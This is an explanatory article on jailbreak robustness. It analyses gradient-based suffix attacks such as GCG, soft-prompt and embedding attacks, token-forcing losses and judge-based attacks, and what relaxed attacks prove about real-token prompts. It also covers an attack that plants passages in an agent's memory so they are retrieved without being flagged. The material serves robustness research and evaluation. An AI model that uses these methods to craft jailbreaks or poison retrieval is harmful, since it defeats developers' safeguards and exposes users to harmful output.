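# How far relaxed adversarial attacks can bound the jailbreak robustness of language models to real tokens

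## Attacking a language model with tokens and with continuous vectors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also produced them by numerical optimization, in which a program keeps altering a prompt until the model complies. Optimization usually relies on the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input lowers some quantity fastest. Gradients are hard to use on text because no tiny change turns one word into another. In a relaxed attack, the attacker instead feeds the model lists of real numbers in place of words, and gradient descent adjusts the numbers. This makes the attack much easier, but the result is usually not something anyone could type into a chat window. It is therefore unclear what the success or failure of a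 relaxed attack proves about prompts that people can type.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which can be written as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table, a matrix with one row per token, selects the token's row. That row is the token's embedding, and the rest of the network uses only the embeddings.

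The embedding table of Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, has 32,016 rows of 4,096 numbers each, according to *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025). Each token is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and almost all of that space contains no tokens. Relaxed attacks depend on the network accepting vectors that aren't in the table, which it does because its arithmetic works on any vector of 4,096 numbers.

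A chat user controls only some of the tokens that reach the model, because the service adds a system prompt and formatting around the user's message. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues left the harmful request unchanged and optimized a run of extra tokens after it, called an adversarial suffix. Putting these tokens after the request is a convention, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also considers putting them before it.

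The optimizer needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues fixed the first few words of an answer that agrees to the request, beginning "Sure, here is", and computed how improbable those words are under the model. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y^\star$ is the chosen opening, $H$ tokens long, the token-forcing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^\star_i \mid x, y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_{i-1}).$$

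A loss of 4.6 means a 1 percent probability that the model opens with exactly those words, a loss of 0.7 means about 50 percent, and a loss of 0 means 100 percent.

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the answer because they wanted suffixes that work on many requests, and forcing a complete harmful answer would tie the attack to one request and one of many possible wordings. Forcing only the first token would be too loose, since a suffix that changes the subject and asks for a joke will also get a "Sure". They chose an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, and relied on the model to continue from there. It usually does, but the loss is still a proxy for compliance, because a model can open with the target words and then decline, or comply in quite different words while the loss stays high.

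### Searching among real tokens

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has $32{,}000^{20}$ possible values, or about $10^{90}$. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a discrete attack typically takes more than 100,000 calls to the model, and 100,000 calls can test only about one in $10^{85}$ of these suffixes. Even changing a single token in a given suffix allows about 640,000 alternatives, too many for Zou and colleagues to test at every step.

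Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to test. It treats the entries of the one-hot vectors as if they could vary continuously and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to them, which gives a rough linear estimate of how every possible swap would change the loss. GCG keeps the most promising tokens for each position, draws a random batch of swaps from among them, runs the model on each to get the true loss, adopts the best swap and repeats the process. It uses the continuous relaxation only to compute the gradient, so every prompt it scores is made of tokens from the model's vocabulary.

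AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, works nearly the same way as GCG but chooses in advance which one position to change at each step. This difference mattered when Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model, produce exact target strings. AutoPrompt succeeded in 25 percent of cases and GCG in 88 percent. Suffixes they had optimized on open models also worked on closed models that they could reach only through text, with success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent on Claude. Researchers still build on GCG. For example, *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps a GCG-style optimizer and changes only how the attacker selects and continues suffixes from several short runs.

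These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack makes the model comply, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the rule for what counts as complying. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used an early rule from Zou and colleagues, which counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the phrases on a list. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "OpenAI". Complete instructions that included a remark about being illegal would therefore count as a refusal, while gibberish that contained none of the phrases would count as a success.

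Later work often uses a second model, the judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, defines the judge as a function of the model's answer and the original request. It leaves out the altered prompt because the attack may have disguised what it asks for. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) also uses a judge model, but it checks an attack at 20 points during its optimization and by default counts it as successful if any of the 20 outputs is harmful. This makes the success rate higher than a single-attempt rate for the same attack. Under any judge, ASR measures what one search found within its budget. It differs from worst-case robustness, which is the share of requests for which no prompt in the allowed set works. Nobody can measure worst-case robustness by trying all $10^{90}$ candidates.

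### Mixtures and free vectors

A discrete prompt is a prompt made of tokens. A suffix of $L$ tokens can be written as a matrix $X$ with $L$ one-hot rows, and the network receives $XW$, where $W$ is the embedding table.

The mildest relaxation lets the entries of $X$ take any value from 0 to 1, as long as each row still sums to 1. A row could hold 0.7 of one token and 0.3 of another. Geisler and colleagues optimize over this set. The possible rows form a simplex, which generalizes a triangle to more dimensions and has one corner for each token. A whole suffix is a point in a product of $L$ simplices. Multiplying by $W$ turns each row into a weighted average of token embeddings. All such averages form the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them. With three tokens, it would be the triangle with their embeddings as corners.

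Converting token weights to an embedding vector loses information. For Llemma-7B, the simplex of token weights has 32,015 dimensions, while the embedding space has 4,096. A vector that mixes all the tokens can therefore also be produced by a family of other mixtures with at least 27,919 dimensions. All these mixtures give the same loss because the network's output depends only on the vector. The vector alone does not determine which tokens went into it.

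An attacker can also use any vector at each position, not just a mixture of token embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues do this and set no limit on the vectors' size, because they want to find the worst behavior the model can produce. Such a vector can lie well outside the convex hull of the token embeddings and be much longer than any of them.

These sets are nested, because a discrete prompt is a mixture with all its weight on one token per position, and every mixture gives a list of vectors. The loss on a discrete prompt doesn't change, because the network receives the same numbers. In optimization theory, an enlarged problem is called a relaxation if it contains every original candidate and assigns each the same loss. The points it adds are called relaxed prompts.

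Not every continuous attack is a relaxation of the search over suffixes. *MixAT* (2025), which trains models against both discrete and continuous attacks, defines a continuous attack as a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ to the embeddings of an existing prompt. The perturbed vectors generally match no tokens. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the distance from each token to its nearest neighbor, the original prompt is the only discrete prompt within reach, so the attack tests only the model's stability around that prompt.

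Attacks on the model's activations, the intermediate vectors that one layer passes to the next, are even further from text. Every input produces some pattern of activations, but an attacker who writes directly into a middle layer can also create patterns that no input produces, whether the input is tokens or free vectors.

### Who can submit what

Schwinn and colleagues observe that most applications built on closed models accept only natural language, so their users can send only discrete prompts. Users can send not quite every token sequence, because they type characters and the tokenizer may split the text of an optimized sequence differently. An attacker who has found a working vector must convert it into tokens to use it against such a service. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), which describes an attack that keeps reasoning models from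 finishing their answers, the simplest conversion consistently failed.

Access to gradients is separate from access to the input. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box attackers, who have its parameters and gradients. GCG and the relaxed attacks both need white-box access to some model. But GCG produces text, so an attacker can compute it on an open model and paste it into a closed one. An attacker can't do the same with a continuous vector, because the closed model offers no way to enter one.

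Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, can run it on their own machine and feed it any vectors they like. Schwinn and colleagues have this attacker in mind, since someone can produce dangerous information or run an influence campaign without using anyone else's interface. The danger doesn't depend on whether the vectors can be converted into tokens, or on how much better the best vectors work than the best text. Showing that an open-weight model resists every possible text prompt would therefore not show that it resists this attacker. Resistance to vectors would not be enough either, since the same person can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Schwinn and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 2 and found that the embedding attack took less compute.

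Only the developer of a closed model and those it trusts can run a relaxed attack on it, and they do so as a test. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at OpenAI on reasoning models of the o1 family, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They used soft tokens, which are optimized vectors that replace tokens, and limited the vectors' norm. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tested a model built for reliable steering against optimized text prompts from a black-box attacker and soft prompts from a white-box attacker. If a model's users will only send text, attacks with soft prompts matter only for what they reveal about attacks with text.

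Models that accept images fall between these two cases. An image encoder turns pixels into vectors, so an ordinary user has nearly continuous control over part of the input, though they can reach only the vectors that the encoder can produce. Zou and colleagues note that this attack surface is larger and easier to optimize over.

### Pseudo-inputs and gradient attacks

The idea of testing a model on things that are not quite inputs predates the jailbreaking of chatbots. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) developed Paul Christiano's proposal for ruling out rare, catastrophic behavior. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the developer penalizes the model for its behavior on them. Some inputs, however, are too hard to produce. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it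 reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had publicly factored. The adversary cannot write that input, but someone may publish the factors after the model is in use. Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe the input instead of producing it. A description of this kind, such as "an input that contains the factors", is called a pseudo-input.

Christiano required that the adversary can easily find a bad pseudo-input if one exists, and that it remains feasible for the model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. These conditions conflict. For example, any adversary can come up with the description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", but no model could behave acceptably under it, so his scheme has to exclude it.

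Continuous vectors meet the first condition well, because gradient descent quickly finds ones that cause bad outputs, but they may not meet the second. If a free vector far from every token can force almost any output, then a model trained to withstand it has to meet a harder requirement than any text would impose.

Hubinger and Christiano were thinking of descriptions in language, though, and the vector attacks grew out of work on gradients for text models. Schwinn and colleagues trace continuous perturbations of word embeddings to BERT and similar models, where researchers used them mostly in training, to improve generalization. HotFlip in 2017 and AutoPrompt after it used gradients on one-hot vectors to choose token swaps, and GCG builds on them. Two other methods, GBDA in 2021 and PEZ in 2023, ran gradient descent on a continuous stand-in for the prompt, but neither produced a match on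 chat models in the exact-string test that GCG passed 88 percent of the time. Discrete search dominated for a while after that. In 2024, Geisler and colleagues returned to relaxed prompts with a method that limits the error the relaxation introduces and ends in real tokens, and it matched GCG with less compute. They still found that effective discrete prompts seemed much harder to find than effective relaxed ones.

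## What a relaxed attack proves, and in which direction

In combinatorial optimization, a relaxation limits how good the best discrete solution can be. Suppose a delivery company wants the cheapest plan and must hire whole trucks. If it solves an easier problem that allows fractions of a truck, such as 3.6 trucks, no plan with whole trucks can cost less than that solution. The same argument applies to prompts, but it requires the true optimum of the easier problem, which gradient descent on a language model isn't guaranteed to find.

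### The inequality

Fix a model, a harmful request, a target opening and a suffix length. Let $D$ be the set of discrete prompts that fit this description and $R$ the set of relaxed prompts. The lowest losses over the two sets are

$$v_D = \min_{x \in D} \mathcal{L}(x), \qquad v_R = \inf_{x \in R} \mathcal{L}(x).$$

The second definition uses an infimum, the greatest lower bound, because the loss over free vectors might keep falling as the vectors grow and never reach a minimum.

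$D$ is finite, so some discrete prompt $x^\star$ has the loss $v_D$. That prompt also belongs to $R$ and has the same loss there. The lowest loss over $R$ can't be higher than the loss of one of its members, so

$$v_R \le \mathcal{L}(x^\star) = v_D.$$

The difference $v_D - v_R$, called the integrality gap, is therefore never negative, regardless of how the network works. Enlarging $R$ can only lower $v_R$, so free vectors give a weaker bound on real tokens than mixtures do.

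We connect losses with robustness by counting a prompt as successful if its loss is at most a threshold $\tau$. The model is vulnerable on this request if $v_D \le \tau$ and robust if $v_D > \tau$. At a threshold of 1.0, a successful prompt makes the model open with the target words at least 37 percent of the time.

### Four results and what follows from them

If gradient descent finds a relaxed prompt with a loss below the threshold, this proves that $v_R \le \tau$. But $v_D$ can be anywhere above $v_R$, so the model may be vulnerable or robust to real tokens. When Zaremba and colleagues put no limit on their soft tokens, adding a few more raised the attack's success rate on math problems to nearly 100 percent. The optimized vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, so their success is weak evidence about what text can do.

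Suppose the relaxed attack fails, and the lowest loss it finds is 1.4. This doesn't prove that text must fail too, even though the attacker had more freedom than any user, because 1.4 is only an upper bound on $v_R$. The true $v_R$ might be 0.1, and $v_D$ might be 0.2. The solver for the truck problem can prove that it has reached the optimum, but the loss of a language model is not a convex function of its input, so gradient descent can stop at a point that is better than its surroundings and far worse than the best.

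*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about discrete attacks, and its experiments show how much a search can miss. They attacked Llama-3-8B behind a filter that rejects unnatural-looking text, using several variants of one search on the same 50 requests. With 100 steps, the reference version succeeded on 88.0 percent. A variant that used gradients to propose tokens averaged 42.7 percent over three runs that differed only in the random seed, with individual results of 42, 82 and 4 percent. With up to 500 steps, the full attack reached 99.3 percent. The model and the filter were the same throughout, so the 4 percent run alone would have made them look far more robust than they were.

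A proof is different from a failed search. If someone proves that every relaxed prompt has a loss of at least $b$, and $b$ is above the threshold, then

$$\tau < b \le v_R \le v_D,$$

and no discrete prompt in the set succeeds, whether or not anyone has looked for it. Of the four results, only this one certifies robustness. It isn't always available, even for a robust model. If $v_R$ is below the threshold and $v_D$ above it, the model is robust but no valid bound on $v_R$ can show it. This is probably the usual situation with free vectors, given how easily they succeed.

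Last, the attacker may round the relaxed prompt to tokens, run the model on those tokens and get a loss below the threshold. Then $v_D \le \tau$, and the model is vulnerable. This proof doesn't depend on the relaxation, which only suggested which tokens to try. Geisler and colleagues run this check at every step of their attack. They take the token with the largest weight at each position, compute the loss on the resulting discrete prompt, and keep the best discrete prompt so far. Their success rate of 87 percent on Vicuna, after 60 seconds of computation per request, therefore applies to real tokens.

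A user must also be able to send the rounded prompt as text. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, call such prompts admissible. A common test is to convert the optimized tokens to text and back and see whether they change. Beyer and colleagues found that this check misses cases where the tokenizer merges characters across the border between the suffix and the rest of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues stopped matching the tokens used in the search to those the model would receive, their 88.0 percent fell to 9.3 percent. Restricting $D$ to admissible prompts cannot lower $v_D$, so a proved lower bound on $v_R$ is still a lower bound on $v_D$, but demonstrating a vulnerability requires an admissible prompt.

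If the rounded prompt fails, the attacker again learns only an upper bound, this time on $v_D$. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested attacks on models that score reasoning steps. One attack was meant to raise a model's score, but the optimized tokens lowered it from 0.658 to 0.437.

### The loss before and after rounding

A relaxed attack that ends in tokens yields two numbers: the relaxed loss it found, $\hat r$, and the loss of the rounded prompt, $\hat d$. The difference between them looks like the price of having to use real tokens. Adding and subtracting $v_D$ and $v_R$ shows that it mixes three quantities:

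$$\hat d - \hat r = \underbrace{(\hat d - v_D)}_{\text{rounding loss}} + \underbrace{(v_D - v_R)}_{\text{integrality gap}} - \underbrace{(\hat r - v_R)}_{\text{search error}}.$$

None of the three terms can be negative. The relaxed search's error is subtracted because a worse search raises $\hat r$ and so shrinks the difference. A weak optimizer can therefore make a large gap look small.

Suppose the threshold is 1.0, $v_R$ is 0.1, the attack finds a relaxed prompt with a loss of 0.3, and rounding gives a prompt with a loss of 2.0. These numbers fit both of the following models.

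| | Vulnerable model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Best discrete loss, $v_D$ | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Rounding loss | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Integrality gap | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Search error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Observed difference | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the first model, some token sequence produces the target opening 45 percent of the time, but the rounding procedure missed it. In the second, no token sequence produces it more than 22 percent of the time. In both cases, the attacker observes a loss of 0.3 before rounding and 2.0 after. A discrete search could settle the matter for the first model by finding a prompt with a loss of 0.9. For the second, every search for such a prompt would fail, and only a proof could show that none exists.

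If the attack finds the exact relaxed optimum, the search error is zero and the observed difference equals the gap plus the rounding loss, so the difference is an upper bound on the gap. In the example, an exact search would have found 0.1 and given a difference of 1.9, which is above the true gap in both models. With an inexact search, the gap can exceed the observed difference by as much as the search error.

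Attackers usually can't check that they have reached the optimum, but the token-forcing loss is an exception because it can't fall below zero. The optimum $v_R$ therefore lies between 0 and $\hat r$, so the search error is at most $\hat r$. For example, a relaxed attack that reaches a loss of 0.01 is within 0.01 of the optimum. The difference after rounding then nearly equals the gap plus the rounding loss. This still gives no lower bound on the gap, since bad rounding could account for the whole difference.

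The attack in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* stopped working when its vector was converted to tokens. The paper attributes this to the nearest token embeddings being farther from the vector than the attack could tolerate. This explains why one way of rounding one vector failed. Tokens far from the vector might still work, and the explanation doesn't establish how large the integrality gap can be.

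### Attacks that leave the tokens out

The inequality doesn't apply to attacks that only perturb the embeddings of an existing prompt by at most $\epsilon$, because the set they search excludes prompts with suffixes. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines both sets. A suffix attack appends $m$ tokens to a prompt of $n$ tokens, while the paper's continuous attack keeps the $n$ positions, so it can't produce a prompt with a suffix, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. The lowest loss in the continuous set may therefore be above or below $v_D$.

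The continuous set could still cover attacks that replace words in the original prompt if $\epsilon$ were large enough. Xhonneux and colleagues set it between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same range to train GPT-2. Even at the top of this range, two embeddings of average length are within $\epsilon$ of each other only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995, meaning they point in almost the same direction. If they are at right angles, the distance between them is about 14 times this $\epsilon$.

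Proofs about small balls often use even smaller radii. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbor, where distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median was 0.106 and the minimum 0.030, while the certified radius was 0.001. Even the closest two tokens were therefore 30 times the radius apart, so the ball around one did not contain the other. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), the radius in a toy experiment was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. The paper warns against treating that radius as a certificate against token attacks.

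*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) states the general rule for text classifiers. If the output stays the same for every vector within distance $\epsilon$ of an input, it stays the same for every text whose embeddings lie within that distance. Like the inequality above, this holds because the embeddings of real texts are a subset of all vectors. The converse fails because almost every vector within that distance corresponds to no word, so a classifier's output may change on some of these vectors without changing on any actual text.

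Some balls do contain a second token. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that distances between vocabulary vectors in Llama and Mistral models go down to zero, so a few tokens have nearly identical vectors. Robustness in a small ball then covers swaps between those tokens. Similarly, the bound in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) is useful for swaps between tokens with similar embeddings, but other swaps fall outside the certified radius.

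Small-ball attacks can still be useful in training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained against them also largely resisted discrete attacks. But this is an experimental finding about particular models and attacks, and the inequality gives no reason to expect it. In *MixAT*, models trained on both continuous and discrete attacks generalized better than models trained on only one kind, which is consistent with neither set of attacks containing the other.

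Without the ball, the relaxed set again contains every token sequence with the same number of tokens. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes such an attack, which runs gradient descent on embeddings with no limit on how far they move. Milder limits have to be checked individually to see whether they exclude real tokens. Zaremba and colleagues capped the length of their soft tokens at the average length of an ordinary embedding, which excludes every token whose embedding is longer than average. A cap at the length of the longest embedding would keep them all. Geisler and colleagues limit the entropy of each mixture, a measure of how widely it spreads its weight over tokens. A single token has zero entropy and always satisfies the limit, so their smaller set is still a relaxation, and its $v_R$ is at least as close to $v_D$ as it would be without the limit.

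### Low loss and harm

Even a perfect bound on $v_D$ applies only to the token-forcing loss, which experiments show can be a poor proxy for harm.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four chat models and labeled the answers by hand, counting only complete and realistic answers to the request as successes. About 90 percent of the attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer refusals, but more than 80 percent of them still failed, because the models more often stopped after the target opening or continued with something harmless. Writing the opening directly into the models' answers, which sets the loss to zero, the lowest value any prompt could reach, didn't raise the success rate by much. A rounded prompt with a low loss therefore proves that an attacker can force the opening, but showing that the model will go on to give a harmful answer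 requires generating the full answer and judging it.

A high loss is also poor evidence of safety. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library, and computed the loss of an answer beginning "Sure, here's". Many of the models trained for safety had extremely high losses even for this harmless request, probably because their training had included harmful answers with the same opening. Their high losses under attack may partly reflect a general tendency to avoid that opening.

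Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed opening with an objective based on a judge. Their attack samples several answers from the model, has the judge score how harmful they are, and changes the prompt to make the more harmful ones more likely. Against a version of Llama 3 with the circuit breaker defense, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful outputs, the success rate rose from 2 percent with the fixed opening to 50 percent. They point out that even a perfect optimizer could produce an attack that fails if it targets the fixed opening.

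The containment argument also applies to harm. If $h(x)$ is the probability that a judge calls the model's answer to $x$ harmful, the highest $h$ over discrete prompts can't exceed the highest $h$ over relaxed prompts. A proof that $h$ stays low on every relaxed prompt would certify what users care about, as far as the judge is right. Computing $h$ exactly would mean summing over every possible harmful answer, so attackers work with a fixed opening or, like Geisler and colleagues, with a handful of samples. A proof about the opening "Sure, here is" would cover much less, because harmful answers can open differently. Llama 3 usually begins its answers with "Here", and when Zhu and colleagues dropped the "Sure" from their targets, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

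## How large the integrality gap can be

The relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the loss of the best discrete prompt. An attacker who has found a good relaxed prompt would also like an upper bound, which would guarantee that some discrete prompt is nearly as good. If the guarantee held within a factor of 2, a relaxed loss of 0.3 would prove that some token sequence has a loss of at most 0.6, even if nobody had found it. Many combinatorial optimization problems have such guarantees, but these depend on the structure of particular objectives, which the loss of an arbitrary neural network doesn't have.

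### Vertex cover

Optimization theorists usually measure the integrality gap as a ratio, although a difference suits a loss that can fall to nearly zero. They also use the term for a whole class of instances, not just for one graph or one model with one request. The survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* defines the gap as the worst-case ratio between the true optimum and the relaxed one. A bound on this ratio lets someone learn about the discrete problem by solving only the relaxed one.

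Vertex cover is a standard example. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that connect pairs of them. The task is to choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge has a chosen vertex at one end or both. With $x_v = 1$ for a chosen vertex and $x_v = 0$ for the others, this means

$$\text{minimize } \sum_v x_v \quad \text{subject to } x_u + x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every edge } uv.$$

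The relaxation lets each $x_v$ take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem a linear program, which computers can solve exactly even for large graphs.

Take the complete graph on $n$ vertices, in which every pair shares an edge. Setting every $x_v$ to one half satisfies all the constraints at a cost of $n/2$. No fractional solution is cheaper. Adding up the constraints for all $n(n-1)/2$ edges counts each vertex $n-1$ times, so $(n-1)\sum_v x_v \ge n(n-1)/2$, and the sum is at least $n/2$. A real cover can omit only one vertex, because the edge between two omitted vertices would have no chosen end, so it costs $n-1$. The ratio is

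$$\frac{n-1}{n/2} = 2 - \frac{2}{n}.$$

With 10 vertices, the linear program gives 5 and the true answer is 9. With 100 vertices, the values are 50 and 99, a ratio of 1.98.

The ratio can't exceed 2 on any graph. In any fractional solution, the values at the two ends of each edge add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. The vertices with values of at least one half therefore form a cover, and rounding their values up to 1 at most doubles their total. This gives $v_R \le v_D \le 2v_R$. If the linear program gives 50, the smallest cover has between 50 and 100 vertices.

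Many graphs have a smaller gap than the worst case. *Integrality Gap of the Vertex Cover Linear Programming Relaxation* (2019) gives an exact formula for each graph's gap, $2 - 2/\chi^f$, where $\chi^f$ is the fractional chromatic number, a measure of how many colors are needed to color neighboring vertices differently. For a complete graph with $n$ vertices, $\chi^f$ is $n$, so the ratio is $2 - 2/n$. If the vertices fall into two groups and edges run only between the groups, $\chi^f$ is 2, so the ratio is 1 and the relaxed value is exact.

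### Maximum cut

The maximum cut problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each vertex $i$ gets a label $x_i$, which is $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other. The number of edges cut is the sum of $(1 - x_i x_j)/2$ over all edges $(i, j)$, because each term is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. Since this is a maximization problem, the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on the largest cut.

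Goemans and Williamson replaced each label with a vector of length 1 and each product $x_i x_j$ with the dot product of two vectors. The result is a semidefinite program, which computers can also solve efficiently. To get back to two groups, they cut the space with a random plane through the origin and put the vertices on each side into one group. If the two vectors of an edge form an angle $\theta$, the plane separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$, while the edge contributes $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to the relaxed value. The first number is always at least 0.878 times the second, and the worst angle is about 134 degrees. Summing over the edges shows that the average cut has at least 0.878 times the relaxed value, and the best cut is at least as good as the average:

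$$0.878\, v_R \le v_D \le v_R.$$

A ring of five vertices comes close to this limit. The best cut contains four of the five edges. The relaxed optimum places neighbors 144 degrees apart and has a value of 4.52, so the ratio is 0.884.

It is NP-hard to approximate vertex cover within any factor below 2, or maximum cut beyond the Goemans–Williamson ratio, meaning that an efficient method for either would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A model at OpenAI proved both results, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists. The best earlier hardness results, as *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives them, were $\sqrt{2}$ and 16/17, which left room for better algorithms. OpenAI's release also contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for many other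 problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a semidefinite relaxation.

Both guarantees rely on a simple formula for the objective. The weight of a vertex cover is a sum over vertices, and each constraint involves only two of them. The size of a cut is a sum over edges, and each term depends on the product of two labels. Rounding changes each term by at most a known factor, so it changes the whole sum by at most that factor. A language model's loss isn't a sum of such simple terms, because each token can affect how the network processes every later one, through dozens of layers and billions of trained parameters.

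### A loss with an unlimited gap

A tiny example shows how bad the gap can be without such structure. Take a prompt with one position and a vocabulary of two tokens, with the numbers $-1$ and $+1$ as their embeddings. A mixture with weight $p$ on the second token has the embedding $x = 2p - 1$, which can be anything from $-1$ to $+1$. Let the loss be

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = Mx^2,$$

where $M$ is a positive number. An equal mixture of the tokens gives $x = 0$ and a loss of 0, so $v_R = 0$. Either token by itself gives a loss of $M$, so $v_D = M$. The difference is $M$, which can be as large as we like, and the ratio is infinite. Longer prompts don't help. With $L$ positions of this kind and the sum of their losses, the relaxed optimum is still 0 and every discrete prompt has a loss of $LM$.

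Without an assumption on the loss, therefore, no function of the relaxed value bounds the discrete value from above. For any proposed bound $v_D \le f(v_R)$, choosing $M > f(0)$ gives a counterexample. A relaxed value of 0 doesn't imply that the discrete value is high either. With the same two tokens and the loss $M(x-1)^2$, the token at $+1$ attains the relaxed optimum of 0, so the discrete value is also 0.

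An ordinary network can implement this example. Two ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0, can compute $|x|$. Suppose a network with two possible outputs uses these units to give the target output the probability $1/(1 + e^{25|x| - 5})$. This probability is 99.3 percent at the midpoint between the tokens, a token-forcing loss of 0.007, but about two in a billion at either token, a loss of 20. An attacker who optimized the mixture would find a nearly perfect attack on a model that almost never produces the target for any real input.

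The example shows only that we can't tell the size of the gap from the relaxed value, not that actual language models have enormous gaps. For a given model, request and suffix length, the gap is a fixed, finite number, and it may be small. Ordinary training on text gives little reason to expect a small gap, though, because it computes the loss only at real token embeddings and never directly constrains the loss between them. Further assumptions can restore a bound. One is a limit on how fast the loss changes, and another is the concavity in each variable that *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (Wang, Wu et al., 2022) requires. Experiments also give some idea of the gaps in particular models.

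### The difficulty of finding the right tokens

Even if a good discrete prompt exists near a relaxed one, finding it may be hard. Finding the nearest token to each vector separately is easy, and takes 640,000 distance calculations for 20 positions and 32,000 tokens. The difficulty is that the network combines the tokens, so the best choice at one position depends on the choices at the others.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) gives a hardness result of this kind for agents with long-term memory. Such an agent uses an encoder network to convert stored passages and incoming queries to vectors, then retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. An attacker wants to plant a passage that is similar enough to a victim's query for the agent to retrieve it, but not so similar that a detector flags it. Proposition 15 states that, for piecewise-linear encoders, it is NP-hard to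 decide whether editing at most $r$ tokens can bring a given passage into that range. These encoders, which include ReLU networks, divide their inputs into regions and act as a linear function on each.

The argument starts from the closest vector problem, which is the problem of finding the point in a lattice closest to a given target. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Gowda makes each basis vector the embedding of one token and uses an encoder that sums the embeddings of the tokens in the passage and applies a ReLU. Choosing a passage then amounts to choosing which basis vectors to add.

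The two problems don't match exactly. A lattice point can use any whole-number multiple of a basis vector, but a passage in this construction either contains a token or doesn't. The closest vector problem also measures distance, while retrieval compares directions. The conclusion still holds, because a different NP-hard problem, subset sum, fits the construction directly. The task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total, such as 12 from the list 3, 5 and 9. Let three tokens have the embeddings $(3,0)$, $(5,0)$ and $(9,0)$, let a fourth have $(0,1)$, and let the query's vector point along $(12,1)$. A passage points in exactly that direction only if it contains the fourth token and tokens whose numbers add up to 12, here 3 and 9. Fractional weights make the problem trivial. For example, no subset adds up to 13, but the 9 plus four fifths of the 5 does.

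Gowda explicitly doesn't claim that the continuous version is hard. Within one region, where the encoder is linear, a standard solver finds the optimum in polynomial time. But a deep network can have an enormous number of regions, so this doesn't make the whole continuous problem easy.

The result applies less directly to jailbreaks than its wording might suggest, because it concerns the similarity between two vectors, not the token-forcing loss. The encoder in the proof also ignores word order and has no attention, and a real transformer's attention and normalization layers aren't piecewise linear. Hardness results for lattices don't transfer automatically either. Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, explains a recent proof that it is NP-hard to approximate the closest vector to within a factor of nearly the square root of the lattice's rank, the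 number of its basis vectors. Gowda's construction changes both the allowed multiples and the measure of closeness, so this factor has no direct meaning for tokens.

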